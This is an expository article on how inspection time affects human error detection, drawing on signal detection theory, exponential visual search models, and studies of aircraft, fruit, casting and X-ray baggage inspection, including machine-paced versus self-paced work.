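# Speed and accuracy in human inspection and verification work

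## How inspection errors are counted and why speed matters

Inspection means examining work to find errors. Factories inspect parts before they ship, airlines inspect fuselages for cracks, and airports inspect bags by X-ray. Proofreaders, auditors, pharmacists and software engineers do much the same job on paper or on a screen. Psychologists have studied industrial inspection since the 1950s, and their most consistent finding is that people miss a good part of what they are looking for. One of the main reasons is time, because a checker with less time for each item looks at less of it and misses errors in the rest.

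An employer who wants twice as many items checked per hour would like to know how many more errors will be missed. Is there a speed above which a checker misses most errors, and can anyone estimate it before the errors turn up in use? These questions arise wherever work comes in faster than people can comfortably check it, and text and code written by AI systems are now a major example.

### Searching and deciding

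*Good Practices in Visual Inspection* (Drury and Watson, 2002), a guide for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), divides an inspector's job into five functions: preparing, getting access to the item, searching it, deciding about anything suspicious, and recording the outcome. Search and decision produce most of the errors. During a search, the eyes jump from point to point about three times a second and take in only a small area around the line of sight at each stop. The search ends when something catches the inspector's attention or when the inspector gives up. In the decision stage, the inspector compares the suspicious mark with a standard and either calls it a fault or lets it pass.

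An inspector can miss a crack by failing to notice it, which is a search error, or by noticing something and wrongly dismissing it, which is a decision error. Inspection records don't show which error occurred. The FAA's *Visual Inspection Research Project Report on Benchmark Inspections* (1996) describes an attempt to separate the two. Twelve experienced airline inspectors were filmed as they each spent two days inspecting a Boeing 737 kept for testing and metal panels with known cracks running out from under the rivets. The researchers took a marked pause at a rivet, with the inspector moving their head or flashlight for a better view, as a sign that the inspector had found something and was judging it. They attributed a miss to search if the inspector moved past a cracked rivet without pausing, and to decision if the inspector studied the rivet but reported no crack.

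By this measure, the inspectors located only 44 to 69% of the cracks. The overall detection rate is roughly the share located multiplied by the share of those the inspector then reported. One inspector located 69% and reported 73% of them, while another located 53% and reported them all. Both detected about half of the cracks, but training in how to judge a mark could have helped only the first. A crack that an inspector noticed but dismissed at a glance would count as never found, so some of the search failures may have been hasty decisions.

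### The basic counts

The *detection rate* is the share of errors that the checker finds, and the *miss rate* is the share the checker misses. A *false alarm* is an error-free item that the checker rejects or flags. An *escaped error* is an error that remains after checking. *Prevalence*, or p, is the share of items that contain an error, and the *inspection rate* is the number of items, lines or pages that one checker inspects per hour.

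Suppose a checker inspects 10,000 items, 1% of which are defective. The checker detects 80% of the defective items and raises a false alarm on 2% of the good ones.

| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective items | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Good items | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| All items | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

Twenty errors escape, and the checker throws out 198 good items. In general, N items leave Np(1 − d) escaped errors and N(1 − p)f wrongly rejected items, where d is the detection rate and f the false alarm rate. Because good items are so much more common, even a 2% false alarm rate fills the reject pile with them: 71% of what this checker rejects is sound. The checker is right about 97.8% of all items, which sounds excellent until one notices that accepting everything unseen would be right 99% of the time. When errors are rare, the percentage of correct answers is close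 to useless as a measure of checking. (Rarity also changes how people behave, and X-ray screeners miss a larger share of targets when targets seldom appear.)

At 500 items an hour, the batch takes 20 hours. If the same checker worked at 1,000 an hour and the detection rate fell to 60%, the firm would save ten hours, but 40 errors would escape instead of 20. The firm would see the savings in its wage bill right away but wouldn't learn of the extra errors until someone downstream ran into them.

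This is also why nobody can calculate a detection rate from ordinary work records, which don't include the 20 escaped errors. Researchers have to use items whose faults they already know, and they often plant the faults themselves, which are then called *seeded errors*. Even then, they must decide what counts as finding a fault. The FAA's panels held 117 cracks, sometimes two at one rivet, and one inspector mostly marked rivets without reporting how many cracks each had. That inspector's detection rate is 22% if the second crack at a marked rivet counts as a miss, and 37% if it counts as found.

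### Skill and willingness to reject

A detection rate alone is a poor guide to a checker's skill, since anyone can reach 100% by rejecting everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed in the 1950s, addresses this by distinguishing between how well a checker can tell good items from bad and how willing they are to reject an item.

The theory assumes that each item gives the checker an impression of how faulty it looks. Faulty items look worse on average, but impressions vary, and some good items look worse than some faulty ones. The checker therefore has to choose a cutoff and reject whatever looks worse. This cutoff is the *criterion*, the amount of evidence the checker demands before calling something an error. The checker's *discriminability*, or d′, is the distance between the average impressions of good and faulty items, measured in standard deviations (the usual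 unit of spread). Drury and Watson regard values between 0 and 2 as relatively poor and values beyond 3 as good.

The checker in the example, with 80% detection and 2% false alarms, has a d′ of about 2.9, if impressions of both kinds of item follow bell curves of equal width. If the same person becomes more willing to reject items and the criterion moves to halfway between the two curves, detection rises to about 93% and false alarms to about 7%. Only seven errors now escape, but some 730 good items are rejected. The checker's eyesight and knowledge have not changed. Instructions, incentives and the stakes can all move a criterion this way. In aviation, for example, a missed defect can lead to structural failure, while a false alarm causes a needless repeat inspection.

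A lower criterion for rejecting items helps only with errors that the checker has located. Two of the best inspectors on the FAA's panels found 69 and 73 of the 117 cracks. The first made 2 false calls at 382 crack-free sites, and the second made 40. Film showed that both had called every crack they located. The second inspector's greater readiness to call doubtful marks therefore gained almost nothing, because nearly all the remaining cracks were ones that neither inspector had stopped to look at. Finding more of those cracks would require more searching, which takes time.

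### How good ordinary inspection is

*The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* (See, Drury and colleagues, 2017) puts the typical error rate at 20 to 30%, the range Drury and Fox reported in 1975. Error rates as low as 1 in 1,000 occur mainly in very simple accept-or-reject tasks. Misses are much more common than false alarms. Some inspections are considerably less accurate than is typical. For example, the paper cites a detection rate of around 50% for liquid penetrant testing, in which inspectors look for surface cracks that a dye has made visible.

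Other compilations give similar results, though accuracy varies widely. *Assessment of the Effect of Cleanliness on the Visual Inspection of Aircraft Engine Blades* (2021) lists accuracies of 76% for acoustical tiles, 67% for piston rings, 52% for highway bridges and 42% for aircraft cargo bays. People are also better at avoiding errors in spreadsheets than at finding them afterwards. Panko, in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016), reports that people enter 95 to 99% of cells correctly, but that in nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants they found on average only 60% of the errors in a finished spreadsheet.

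Inspection accuracy can be low even where the stakes are high. In *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*, See (2015) tested 82 inspectors from the US nuclear weapons complex on 140 parts with eight kinds of defect. See's slides for the *Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (2014) describe the design. The parts were foil tabs from components critical to both detonation and safety. The plan was to recruit people who had inspected routinely for at least a year and train them to 90% accuracy before the test. Each inspector judged 100 tabs and then 40 more that an earlier inspector had judged with low or medium confidence. They took about a minute per tab. In the preliminary data, accuracy ranged from roughly 10% for some defect types to 90% for others.

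The inspectors rejected 85% of the defective parts, compared with an industry average of 80% according to See. They also rejected 35% of the good parts. Sending doubtful parts to a second inspector was neither an effective nor an efficient way to improve overall accuracy.

The 85% looks much less impressive under signal detection theory. If we treat the group as a single checker, those two rates imply a d′ of about 1.4. The theory predicts that if the same inspectors had tightened their criterion until they rejected only 2% of good parts, they would have caught about 26% of the defective ones. This calculation is rough because pooled rates hide the differences between people, but it shows how much the detection rate depended on the inspectors being willing to scrap good parts.

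The confusion between measures also appears in the literature. The 2021 compilation gives a "detection accuracy" of 75% for nuclear weapons parts. In See's experiment, inspectors rejected 85% of bad parts, which is the detection rate, and accepted 65% of good parts. If the entry refers to that experiment, its 75% equals the average of those two rates, not the detection rate. Rates reported for different inspection tasks often measure different things, so ranking occupations by them would be of little use.

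### Why the answer needs a curve

All of these figures also describe performance only at the speed the inspectors happened to be working, so a single rate can't be used to predict performance at another speed.

In *Two-component model of security inspection*, Ghylin, Drury and Schwaninger distinguish two limits on performance. In a resource-limited process, more time improves detection because the checker is still searching. More time doesn't help in a data-limited process, because the checker has already seen the fault and cannot tell that it is one. Most inspection tasks have both limits, so detection rises with time and then levels off. They fitted a curve of this shape to data from 416 airport screeners, who each judged 40 X-ray images of bags, half of them containing a bomb. The curve explained about 80% of the variation in the data on average. For security reasons, they multiplied the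 published detection figures by an undisclosed constant, so the results support the shape of the curve but don't show the actual detection rates.

The *speed-accuracy curve* plots the detection rate against the time spent per item. Two numbers largely determine the curve. The *mean search time*, τ, is the average time a checker needs to find an error that they can recognise. The *detection ceiling*, c, is the share of errors that the checker would recognise with unlimited time.

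Two checkers who each spend a minute per item can both find 60% of the errors for different reasons. One takes six seconds on average to come upon an error but recognises only 60% of them, however long the search lasts. The other would recognise 95% but takes a full minute on average to come upon one. Under the exponential search model used in factory inspection, if the time per item is halved, the first checker still finds about 60% while the second drops to 37%. If it is doubled, the first gains nothing while the second reaches 82%. The *half-detection rate*, the inspection rate above which a checker finds fewer than half of the errors present, is about 335 items an hour for the first and 80 for the second. This difference can't be inferred from their identical error rates at one minute. A checker who would recognise fewer than half of the errors even with unlimited time has no half-detection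 rate, because they miss most errors at any speed.

Comparing slow inspectors with fast ones does not produce such a curve, because people differ in skill as well as pace. Among the FAA's twelve inspectors, time spent on the rivet panels predicted performance poorly. On another task, an area of the fuselage with 24 cracked clips, the slowest inspector took 115 minutes and found 17 of them, while the most successful took 70 minutes and found 21. Inspectors who were slower over the whole two days did tend to be more accurate on the clips, so time may still have mattered. But with a dozen inspectors, differences in skill can easily hide its effect.

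Comparing one person's quick answers with their slow ones is no better when the work is *self-paced* (the checker decides when the next item comes). The trained screeners in Ghylin and colleagues' data took an average of 5.7 seconds when they caught a bomb and 8.9 seconds when they missed one. A search stops once it succeeds, so easy finds are quick and failed searches take longer. The difference therefore doesn't show that haste improves detection. To trace the curve, an experimenter has to set the time for each item and give the same people longer on some items than on others.

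## Factory inspectors and the search model that links time to detection

Pasternak, Lidror and Engel (1989), in *The effect of the incidence of defect on orange inspection time*, describe an experiment of this kind in an Israeli packing house. Oranges rolled past at a fixed speed on tables with an inspector on each side. The researchers varied how much fruit they fed onto the tables, which changed the time available for each orange. An expert had sorted the fruit beforehand and marked it with fluorescent dye, so that ultraviolet light would later show what the inspectors had let through. The same four experienced women did all the sorting, and they didn't know that anyone was testing them. Over 188 tests of 1,000 oranges each, they removed these shares of the defective fruit:

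| Minutes per 1,000 oranges | Serious defects removed | Slight defects removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 46% | 14% |
| 6.9 | 59% | 21% |
| 9.7 | 60% | 25% |
| 13.9 | 72% | 38% |

A serious defect makes an orange unmarketable, while a slight one only keeps it out of the better grades. When the inspectors had nearly four times as long, they removed about one and a half times as many oranges with serious defects and almost three times as many with slight ones. Researchers explain this relationship between time and detection with a model of how the eye searches, which can also be used to estimate detection at other speeds.

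### From single glances to a curve

Suppose an inspector is looking for one scratch on a metal plate. Researchers call each stop of the eye a *fixation* and the small area the eye takes in during that stop the *visual lobe*. Suppose also that each fixation lasts a third of a second, the lobe covers one eighteenth of the plate, and the inspector notices the scratch whenever it falls inside the lobe.

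If each fixation lands at random, regardless of where the inspector has already looked, each has a 17/18 chance of missing the scratch. The chance of missing it in k fixations is therefore (17/18)^k. An inspector can make 18 fixations in six seconds, which leaves a 36% chance of still not having seen the scratch.

More generally, let a fixation last t₀ seconds and have a chance q of revealing the defect. An inspector who searches for t seconds makes t/t₀ fixations, so the chance of finding the defect is 1 − (1 − q)^(t/t₀). When q is small, 1 − q is almost exactly exp(−q), and the expression becomes

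P(t) = 1 − exp(−t/τ), where τ = t₀/q.

This is the exponential search model, and τ is the mean search time. For the plate, τ is one third of a second divided by one eighteenth, or six seconds. The formula gives a 63% chance of detection after six seconds, compared with 64% from counting the fixations one by one.

A random searcher doesn't remember where they have already looked, so each additional six seconds uncovers the same share of the remaining defects. Detection reaches 63% after six seconds, 86% after 12 and 95% after 18. The first six seconds therefore add 63 percentage points and the third six seconds add only 9, although the inspector works just as hard throughout.

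Drury and Watson break the mean search time down further, into τ = t₀A/(av), where A is the area to search, a is the area of the lobe, and v is the chance of noticing a defect inside it. An item twice as large takes twice as long to search equally well. Better contrast, less clutter and sharper peripheral vision all enlarge the lobe and shorten the search. Reducing the fixation time, t₀, offers little because people cannot easily learn to do it.

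Several defects on one item make it easier to reject but harder to check completely. With three identical scratches on the plate, the mean time to find the first drops from six seconds to two, and after six seconds the inspector has a 95% chance of having found at least one. If the inspector keeps looking after the first find and each remaining scratch stays equally hard to find, the chance of having found all three by then is only 25%. Finding one scratch is enough if the factory discards the whole plate, but the inspector must find all three if each has to be repaired.

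### Systematic search and imperfect memory

A perfectly systematic inspector would never look at the same part of a plate twice and would cover all 18 areas in six seconds. Detection would rise in a straight line, to 50% after three seconds and 100% after six. An inspector who searched at random would reach 39% and 63% at those times.

Real inspectors search in a way that is between random and systematic. Drury and Watson report that inspectors' eye movements look very random on circuit boards and partly systematic on aircraft structures. Arani, Karwan and Drury, in *A variable-memory model of visual search* (1984), proposed that inspectors intend to search systematically but forget where they have looked. In their model, perfect memory gives the systematic curve, no memory gives the random curve, and partial memory gives curves between the two.

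The FAA researchers saw this kind of forgetting on their Boeing 737. Some inspectors worked along the fuselage one bay at a time but skipped around within each bay. They lost their place most often after stopping to mark and describe an obvious defect.

*Optimum speed of visual inspection using a systematic search strategy* (1995) treats random search as the lower bound on performance and systematic search as the upper. For the plate, a random searcher finds half of the scratches at 866 plates an hour and a systematic one at 1,200. The bounds are much further apart at 90% detection, where the rates are 261 and 667. So an error about the search strategy affects the estimated speed for 50% detection less than the estimated speed for 90%.

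The gap narrows if inspectors sometimes look straight at a scratch without noticing it. If the lobe covers a ninth of the plate and inspectors have an even chance of noticing a scratch inside it, the random searcher's τ is still six seconds. The systematic inspector now covers the plate in three seconds but finds only half of the scratches, and has to start again. If each new pass finds half of the remaining scratches, detection reaches 75% after six seconds and 87.5% after nine, against 63% and 78% for random search. The two curves are now similar in shape, which helps to explain why Arani and colleagues found that both models reproduced the distribution of search times well even though neither fully matched the eye movements. A good fit to detection times is therefore weak evidence that inspectors search at random.

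Even a systematic inspector loses some time when neighbouring fixations overlap. *Extension of the visual search models of inspection* (2007) derives separate detection curves for searches with and without this overlap. An inspector who overlaps each look with the last by a quarter would need about eight seconds to search the plate instead of six.

Inspectors don't give every place the same attention, which is a harder problem for all these models. One inspector in the FAA study knew from experience where a certain crack ought to be and fetched a magnifying glass to look for it, but missed a clearly visible 1.5-inch crack three inches away. Only five of the twelve inspectors reported another, obscured crack, and one of them found it because a drawing on the job card had shown where such cracks form. Knowledge like this shortens the search for expected defects and can lengthen it for the rest.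 A single τ averages over both, so it may badly overstate how quickly an inspector will find something unusual.

### Errors that more searching won't find

In the model so far, an inspector with enough time finds everything. Adding the detection ceiling, c, corrects this:

d(t) = c(1 − exp(−t/τ)).

To find the time at which detection reaches one half, set d(t) to 0.5. Then exp(−t/τ) = 1 − 0.5/c, and therefore

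t = τ ln(c/(c − 0.5)).

Dividing 3,600 by this number of seconds gives the half-detection rate in items per hour. With τ at six seconds and a ceiling of 100%, the time is 4.16 seconds and the rate is 866 items an hour. Lowering the ceiling to 80% raises the time to 5.9 seconds and cuts the rate to about 612. At a ceiling of 55% the rate is 250, because the inspector has to find nearly every recognisable defect to reach half of the total. When the ceiling is this low, a small error in measuring it produces a large error in the half-detection rate.

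The ceiling matters even more for stricter targets. An inspector who can recognise every defect finds 90% of them at 261 items an hour. An inspector with a ceiling of 80% can't reach 90% at any speed, and slowing the work would only cost money.

The same calculation works for the oranges. Pasternak and colleagues fitted detection of serious defects with 1 − 0.762 exp(−0.0784t), where t is in minutes per 1,000 fruit. On this curve, inspectors find half the serious defects when given 5.4 minutes per 1,000 fruit, or about 11,200 oranges an hour. For slight defects, the fitted curve is 1 − 0.958 exp(−0.0267t), and finding half takes about 24 minutes per 1,000 fruit, or about 2,500 oranges an hour. The second estimate is less certain because no test allowed more than about 14 minutes. The rate for serious defects is more than four times the rate for slight ones, even with the same inspectors and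 fruit, so any single figure for a job depends on its mix of easy and hard errors.

The curve for serious defects also implies that inspectors would remove 24% of them in zero time, which is impossible. Some bad oranges were probably conspicuous enough to spot at a glance, while others took a search, and one exponential can't describe both groups. The equation is useful within the range of speeds the researchers tested but would be far too optimistic at much higher ones. The data also don't show where detection would level off. The fitted equations assume that it would eventually reach 100%, but the slowest tests ended well before any plateau appeared.

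### Time spent on things other than searching

Part of the time allotted to an item goes on picking it up, turning it, marking defects and deciding about them. Drury and Watson show this with magnetic-particle inspection of steel bars, in which iron powder gathers along cracks. The fitted curve, with t in minutes per bar, is

d(t) = 1 − exp(−(t − 1.33)/1.45).

The first 1.33 minutes find nothing. The search itself has a mean time of 1.45 minutes.

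This fixed handling time makes detection much more sensitive to pace. On the fitted curve, an inspector who handles 13 bars an hour finds 90% of the defects. At 26 bars an hour, the inspector finds only 50%, because each bar takes as long to handle as before and all the time saved comes from searching. Without the fixed time, doubling the speed would have cut detection only from 90% to 68%. At 45 bars an hour, handling takes up the whole hour and leaves no time to search.

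Reducing the fixed time can therefore help as much as slowing down. Drury and Watson consider cutting it from 1.33 minutes to 0.33, for example with better tools or easier paperwork. For an inspector who spends two minutes on each bar, this would raise detection from 37% to 68% with no loss of output. Drury (1994), in *The speed-accuracy trade-off in industry*, uses this kind of difference to explain why factories that improve quality often gain throughput as well, even though speed and accuracy trade off in tasks that depend on effort over time. The trade-off describes movement along a single curve, and factories can improve both by changing the work so that a better curve applies.

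With fixed time included, the time per item needed for half-detection is t = h + τ ln(c/(c − 0.5)), where h is the time per item spent on everything except searching. Anyone who measures only total time and ignores h will underestimate how much a faster pace reduces detection.

Uneven pacing also lowers detection. If an inspector has a τ of six seconds and no fixed time, spending six seconds on every item finds 63% of defects. Spending two seconds on half of the items and ten on the others keeps the average pace the same but lowers detection to 55%, because the extra time on the slow items doesn't make up for the defects missed on the rushed ones. A manager who knows only the average number of items per hour will tend to overestimate detection, and this is one reason Drury and Watson recommend a consistent pace.

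### More defects found, and many more missed

A faster inspector can miss a growing share of defects and still find more of them each hour. The following figures assume a τ of six seconds, a ceiling of 100%, no fixed time, and defects in 5% of items:

| Items per hour | Share of defects found | Defects found per hour | Defects missed per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 86% | 13.0 | 2.0 |
| 600 | 63% | 19.0 | 11.0 |
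| 1,200 | 39% | 23.6 | 36.4 |
| 2,400 | 22% | 26.5 | 93.5 |

The number of defects found keeps rising towards a limit of 30 an hour. A second spent on a fresh item is always worth more than another second on a partly searched one, because some of the defects there have already turned up. An inspector who only wanted to find as many defects as possible per hour would therefore skim everything. Skimming is sensible if the unchecked items will stay in a warehouse until someone gets to them, but it is a bad way to run a final check, because everything the inspector passes goes to customers.

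The orange inspections followed this pattern. If 5% of the fruit had serious defects, the inspectors would have removed about 156 defective oranges an hour at the slowest supply rate and 387 at the fastest. They would also have let through about 60 an hour at the slowest rate and 447 at the fastest. A supervisor who counted only rejected fruit would have thought productivity had more than doubled.

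The fixed time spent handling each bar limits this. On the curve for the steel bars, defects found per hour peak at about 20 bars an hour, where the inspector catches two thirds of the defects. Beyond that pace, handling takes up so much of each hour that the inspector finds fewer defects in total as well as a smaller share.

### More time, more false rejections

Inspectors miss fewer defects when they have more time, but they also raise more false alarms. Drury and Watson reproduce a 1976 experiment by Schmidt, Schmidt and Jarabek, in which inspectors checked alloy castings at four speeds, all under a second per casting. With more time, they caught more of the bad castings but rejected more of the good ones. The experimenters then improved the lighting with an extra fluorescent tube and a yellow spotlight. Inspectors working at the same speeds then caught more bad castings and rejected fewer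 good ones.

Drury had included the rise in false rejections in a 1975 model of sheet-material inspection. The model separates searching from deciding. An inspector who searches longer finds more marks, including harmless ones, and may misjudge each one. Suppose every good item has one harmless blemish, which takes six seconds on average to find, and the inspector mistakes 5% of the blemishes found for defects. The inspector then rejects 2.0% of good items at three seconds per item and 4.3% at twelve. Over the same range, an inspector who could find at most 80% of real defects with unlimited time goes from finding 31% of them to finding 69%.

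The inspector's criterion has not moved in this example. A false alarm rate that rises with inspection time can look like growing caution when the inspector is simply seeing more. (The literature review in the FAA report describes the effect of speed the other way round, with hurried inspectors rejecting more of both the good and the bad items. The castings contradict this, and the wording was probably a slip.)

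### How well the model fits

Drury reported seven studies of inspection speed in *The effect of speed of working on industrial inspection accuracy* (1973). The results were similar across products, which suggests that the trade-off between speed and accuracy comes from the way people search rather than from anything peculiar to one factory. The paper's theoretical models only partly explained the effects. Drury also used the trade-off to calculate an economically optimal speed, which depends on the cost of time and missed errors and on who pays for them.

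Most later tests come from airports. In *Change of search time and non-search time in X-ray baggage screening*, Koller, Drury and Schwaninger fitted the full model, with a ceiling and fixed time, to 193 screeners who each judged 256 images of bags. The average fit was very close, with an r² of 0.96 for correct detections and 0.91 for false alarms (1 would be a perfect fit). In *Large-scale validation of a security inspection model*, Drury, Ghylin and Schwaninger (2007) brought together four data sets from two continents, covering 564 experienced screeners and 58 novices in simulated screening. They added a new experiment with 22 screeners and 24 other people. The results supported the model in all but one comparison.

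These fits are weaker evidence than they appear. Koller and colleagues put each screener's correct detections in order of response time and fitted the curve to the running total, rather than imposing different time limits. A running total can only rise, and the researchers set its final height to the screener's actual hit rate, so a smooth curve was likely to fit well whatever the screener was doing. That final height may also be below the screener's true ceiling. The images disappeared after ten seconds and screeners could answer sooner, so they might have recognised some of the threats they missed if they had searched for longer.

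The method is sound only if a curve built from people's own stopping times matches the curve an experimenter would get by imposing time limits. Drury and Forsman (1996), in *Measurement of the speed accuracy operating characteristic for visual search*, tested this with twelve practised people on a computer-generated search task. The two methods differed significantly in only one of fifteen comparisons. The result is encouraging, but twelve people are too few to rule out moderate differences, and searching a generated display is simpler than most inspection jobs. The studies of oranges and castings are better evidence for the trade-off itself, because the researchers controlled the time.

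### Fast inspectors who are also accurate

In *Studies of Visual Inspection*, Schoonard, Gould and Miller (1973) reported that a sixfold change in speed changed accuracy less than twofold, and that the most accurate inspectors were also the fastest. These results seem to conflict with the idea that haste causes misses.

The first result is compatible with the exponential curve. Suppose that inspectors working at top speed spend one mean search time on each item, and so find 63% of the defects they can recognise. With six times as long, they could find at most 100%, so detection must rise less than twofold, but misses among the recognisable defects would fall from 37% to about 0.2%. Whether this change counts as small depends on whether it is measured by defects found or defects missed.

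The second result compares different people, whose curves can differ greatly. Suppose a skilled inspector has a τ of three seconds and spends five seconds on each item, while a less skilled one has a τ of twelve seconds and spends ten. If both have a ceiling of 100%, the skilled inspector finds 81% of the defects and the other finds 57%, so the faster worker is more accurate. But halving the skilled inspector's time to 2.5 seconds lowers detection to 57%, and doubling the other's time to twenty seconds raises it to 81%. Each inspector does worse with less time, even though comparing the two seems to show that speed and accuracy go together.

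A manager who saw only the comparison might tell the slower inspector to speed up. At five seconds per item, this inspector would find 34% of the defects.

Skill does vary enough for this to happen. Earlier studies in the US Air Force and the nuclear power industry had found wide differences in inspectors' proficiency (Flight Safety Foundation, 1996). The FAA researchers also ran a second experiment that removed differences in pace by giving 24 aircraft technicians the same ten minutes for each set of cracked panels. Technicians with poor peripheral vision, as measured by a timed card-sorting test, found fewer cracks (correlation −0.61). The search model predicts this, since a smaller visual lobe means a longer τ. The relationship was less consistent among the twelve inspectors on the Boeing 737, and on one task it was reversed.

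In the main FAA study, one inspector finished the rivet panels in 15 minutes and another took 95, but film showed that they located almost the same share of the cracks, 46% and 48%. Three others took 30 minutes each and detected 45, 50 and 69 of the 117 cracks. The inspector with the fewest detections, 22, spent an hour on the panels. This inspector located about half of the cracks but dismissed more than half of those, so the main problem was recognition, which more searching would have done little to improve.

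Some of the differences in time came from task order and reporting rather than care. The first six inspectors began with a large panel that had few cracks, and they worked very slowly because they weren't sure what they were looking for. The researchers then moved this panel to the end for the other six. Across all the tasks, each defect an inspector reported added about 25 seconds, so someone who reported more would take longer even if they searched no more thoroughly.

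On the fuselage clips, inspectors who worked more slowly over the whole two days tended to be more accurate, with a fairly strong rank correlation of 0.77. The correlation with time on that task alone was only 0.44, weak enough to be chance. The three inspectors who found the most cracked clips had also done this kind of work on a 737 most recently, so they may have done well because they were unhurried or because they knew where the cracks would be.

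## Inspection lines where the machine sets the pace

Inspectors who control their own speed can spend longer on difficult items and make up the time on easy ones. On a *machine-paced* line, equipment controls when the next item arrives, so every item gets roughly the same few seconds. A fixed pace could therefore lower detection even if the average speed stays the same.

### Time spent on the wrong items

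Suppose a line carries equal numbers of simple and complicated items, and defects are equally common in both. The mean search time, τ, is 1 second for simple items and 10 seconds for complicated ones. The line allows 6 seconds per item, and the inspector could recognise every defect given enough time. Under the exponential search model, the inspector finds nearly all the defects on simple items but only 45% of those on complicated ones, or 72% overall. The last 3 seconds spent on each simple item add little, since the first 3 are enough to find 95% of the defects there.

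An inspector free to move time around should shift it to the complicated items until one more second would find as many defects on either kind. This happens when

(1/τ₁) exp(−t₁/τ₁) = (1/τ₂) exp(−t₂/τ₂).

With an average of six seconds per item, the solution gives simple items about 3.2 seconds and complicated ones 8.8. Detection falls to 96% on simple items but rises to 59% on complicated ones, for 77% overall. A line that gave every item the same time would have to slow to 7.9 seconds per item to match that overall rate, losing about a quarter of its output.

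The inspector has to be able to tell at a glance which items are complicated. If all the items look alike and only the defects differ, the inspector can't tell which ones need more time. Poor judgement can also give worse results than a fixed pace. Spending nine seconds on simple items and three on complicated ones would find only 63% of the defects. Drury and Watson's advice to keep a consistent pace still holds for items that are equally hard to search.

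Inspectors who control the pace may also stop too early. In this example, even someone who divided their time perfectly would lose the whole advantage if their average fell below about five seconds. In *Human performance in sampling inspection* (1979), a study of 60 students, the points at which self-paced inspectors stopped searching closely matched a model of systematic search. Stopping after one careful pass leaves behind any defects the inspector looked at without noticing, whereas a conveyor that kept the item in view for longer would allow a second pass. (Searchers also tend to give up sooner when errors are rare, as X-ray screening shows.)

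### Experiments that compare the two

Schlegel and Beneke (1986), in *A Study of Self-Paced and Machine-Paced Inspection*, tested twelve psychology undergraduates, six at a fixed pace and six at their own. The students judged computer displays of a symmetrical cross, made of the letter I, against a background of scattered zeros inside a square border. About half of the displays had one of three flaws: the cross sat one position too far to the side, one of its vertical arms had an extra I, or a T had replaced one of the I's.

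Each student judged four sets of 72 displays, looking for one specified flaw in two of the sets and for all three in the others. The machine-paced group saw each display for either half a second or one second. The self-paced group could look until they answered, and their instructions stressed speed for some sets and accuracy for others. The table gives the share of correct answers, with the self-paced group's average response times in brackets:

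| | One flaw type | Three flaw types |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-paced, half a second | 88% | 83% |
| Machine-paced, one second | 95% | 86% |
| Self-paced, speed stressed | 96% (0.76 s) | 90% (1.04 s) |
| Self-paced, accuracy stressed | 96% (0.93 s) | 94% (1.68 s) |

These figures count good displays too, so guessing would score about 50%. In the machine-paced group, the longer viewing time significantly improved accuracy, from an average of 85% to 90%. The instructions made no significant difference to the self-paced group. (The paper's text gives that group's two averages, 93% and 95%, the other way round from its table.)

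Schlegel and Beneke concluded that pacing made no difference as long as people had enough time to look. But the self-paced group was right 94% of the time overall, against 90% for the machine-paced group at one second, and with six people in each group, a real difference of that size could easily fail to reach significance. The groups' average times also differed. They were closest in the search for three flaws, where self-paced students took 1.04 seconds and scored 90%, and machine-paced students had one second and scored 86%.

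The design was also a poor test of a relentless pace. Each set lasted about fifteen minutes, or more than twelve seconds per display, so the machine-paced students apparently had plenty of time to decide after each display vanished. Because the displays were all much alike, the self-paced students had little to gain from spending longer on some and less on others.

McFarling and Heimstra (1975) used more varied material. As Schlegel and Beneke describe the experiment, people inspected 255 slides of printed circuits. Half the inspectors worked at a fixed pace that took 52 minutes, or about twelve seconds a slide. The other half set their own pace but were asked to try to finish in the same time. The self-paced inspectors detected more defects and rated the work as less uncomfortable. Embrey (1976), in *Signal Detection Theory in the Analysis and Optimisation of Industrial Inspection Tasks*,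 adds that as the circuits became more complex, decision times rose more in the self-paced group than in the machine-paced one, which is the shift of time towards harder items that the example predicts. However, the self-paced group may have taken longer than asked, so extra time may explain part of its advantage.

According to Embrey, Sury (1964) showed that pacing can make people perform worse even when the machine runs at the average speed they had chosen for themselves.

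Eskew and Riche (1982), in *Pacing and Locus of Control in Quality Control Inspection*, controlled time even more tightly. Self-paced inspectors could press a button to delay the next circuit diagram, and each had a machine-paced partner who saw the diagrams on the same schedule. Schlegel and Beneke report that the self-paced partner still did better. In their own summary, Eskew and Riche mention no such general advantage, but describe an effect on the criterion that depended on personality. Among self-paced inspectors, those who believed they controlled events in their lives made fewer false alarms than those who attributed events to outside forces, but among machine-paced inspectors the pattern was reversed.

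This design isolates the effect of controlling the pace. It can't show how much inspectors gain by shifting time from easier items to harder ones, because when one person pauses over a difficult diagram, the partner gets the same extra seconds on it and probably needs them too.

Roll (1981), in *The Effect of Machine Pacing of Simulated Inspection Tasks*, had 16 students check slides of integrated circuits in 18-minute sessions, with a new slide every 15 seconds, every 30 seconds or whenever they were ready. Their scores suggest that they got through about 75 slides in the first self-paced session, which happened to be almost exactly the faster machine's rate. They were right on 22% of the slides, against 19% when the machine set that pace. With scores this low, the students had probably not learned the standards well enough for pacing to matter much. Heart rates averaged 78 to 81 beats a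 minute in every session, compared with 69 at rest, so the experiment gives no sign that a faster machine caused errors through stress.

Not every experiment has found that self-pacing improves accuracy. In *The effects of pacing on complex decision making inspection performance*, twelve trained people sorted a simulated product into four grades under six conditions, which varied the speed and rigidity of the pace. Their accuracy held up in all six conditions, and only their heart rate variability, the study's measure of mental effort, changed. People may make up for an awkward pace by trying harder, at least when the work depends more on judgement than on search.

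The evidence suggests that a fixed pace itself somewhat worsens inspection performance when items vary in difficulty, but the size of the effect is much less certain. The gain of five percentage points in the example assumes a tenfold difference in search time, and the effect would be smaller on a line with more uniform products.

### Looking for several flaws at once

Inspectors also need more time per item when they have more flaws to look for. With one second per display, the machine-paced students in Schlegel and Beneke's study made errors on 5% of displays when looking for one flaw and 14% when looking for three. With half a second, they made errors on 12% when looking for one flaw, slightly fewer than when looking for three with a full second.

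The self-paced students slowed down on the harder task, from an average of 0.84 seconds to 1.36. They took about 60% longer to look for three times as many kinds of flaw, so they can't have made a complete separate search for each. *Task complexity in visual inspection*, which used both industrial workers and students, also found that varying the number of fault types between two, four and six had a large effect on search. Using different standards for different faults mainly affected the decision stage.

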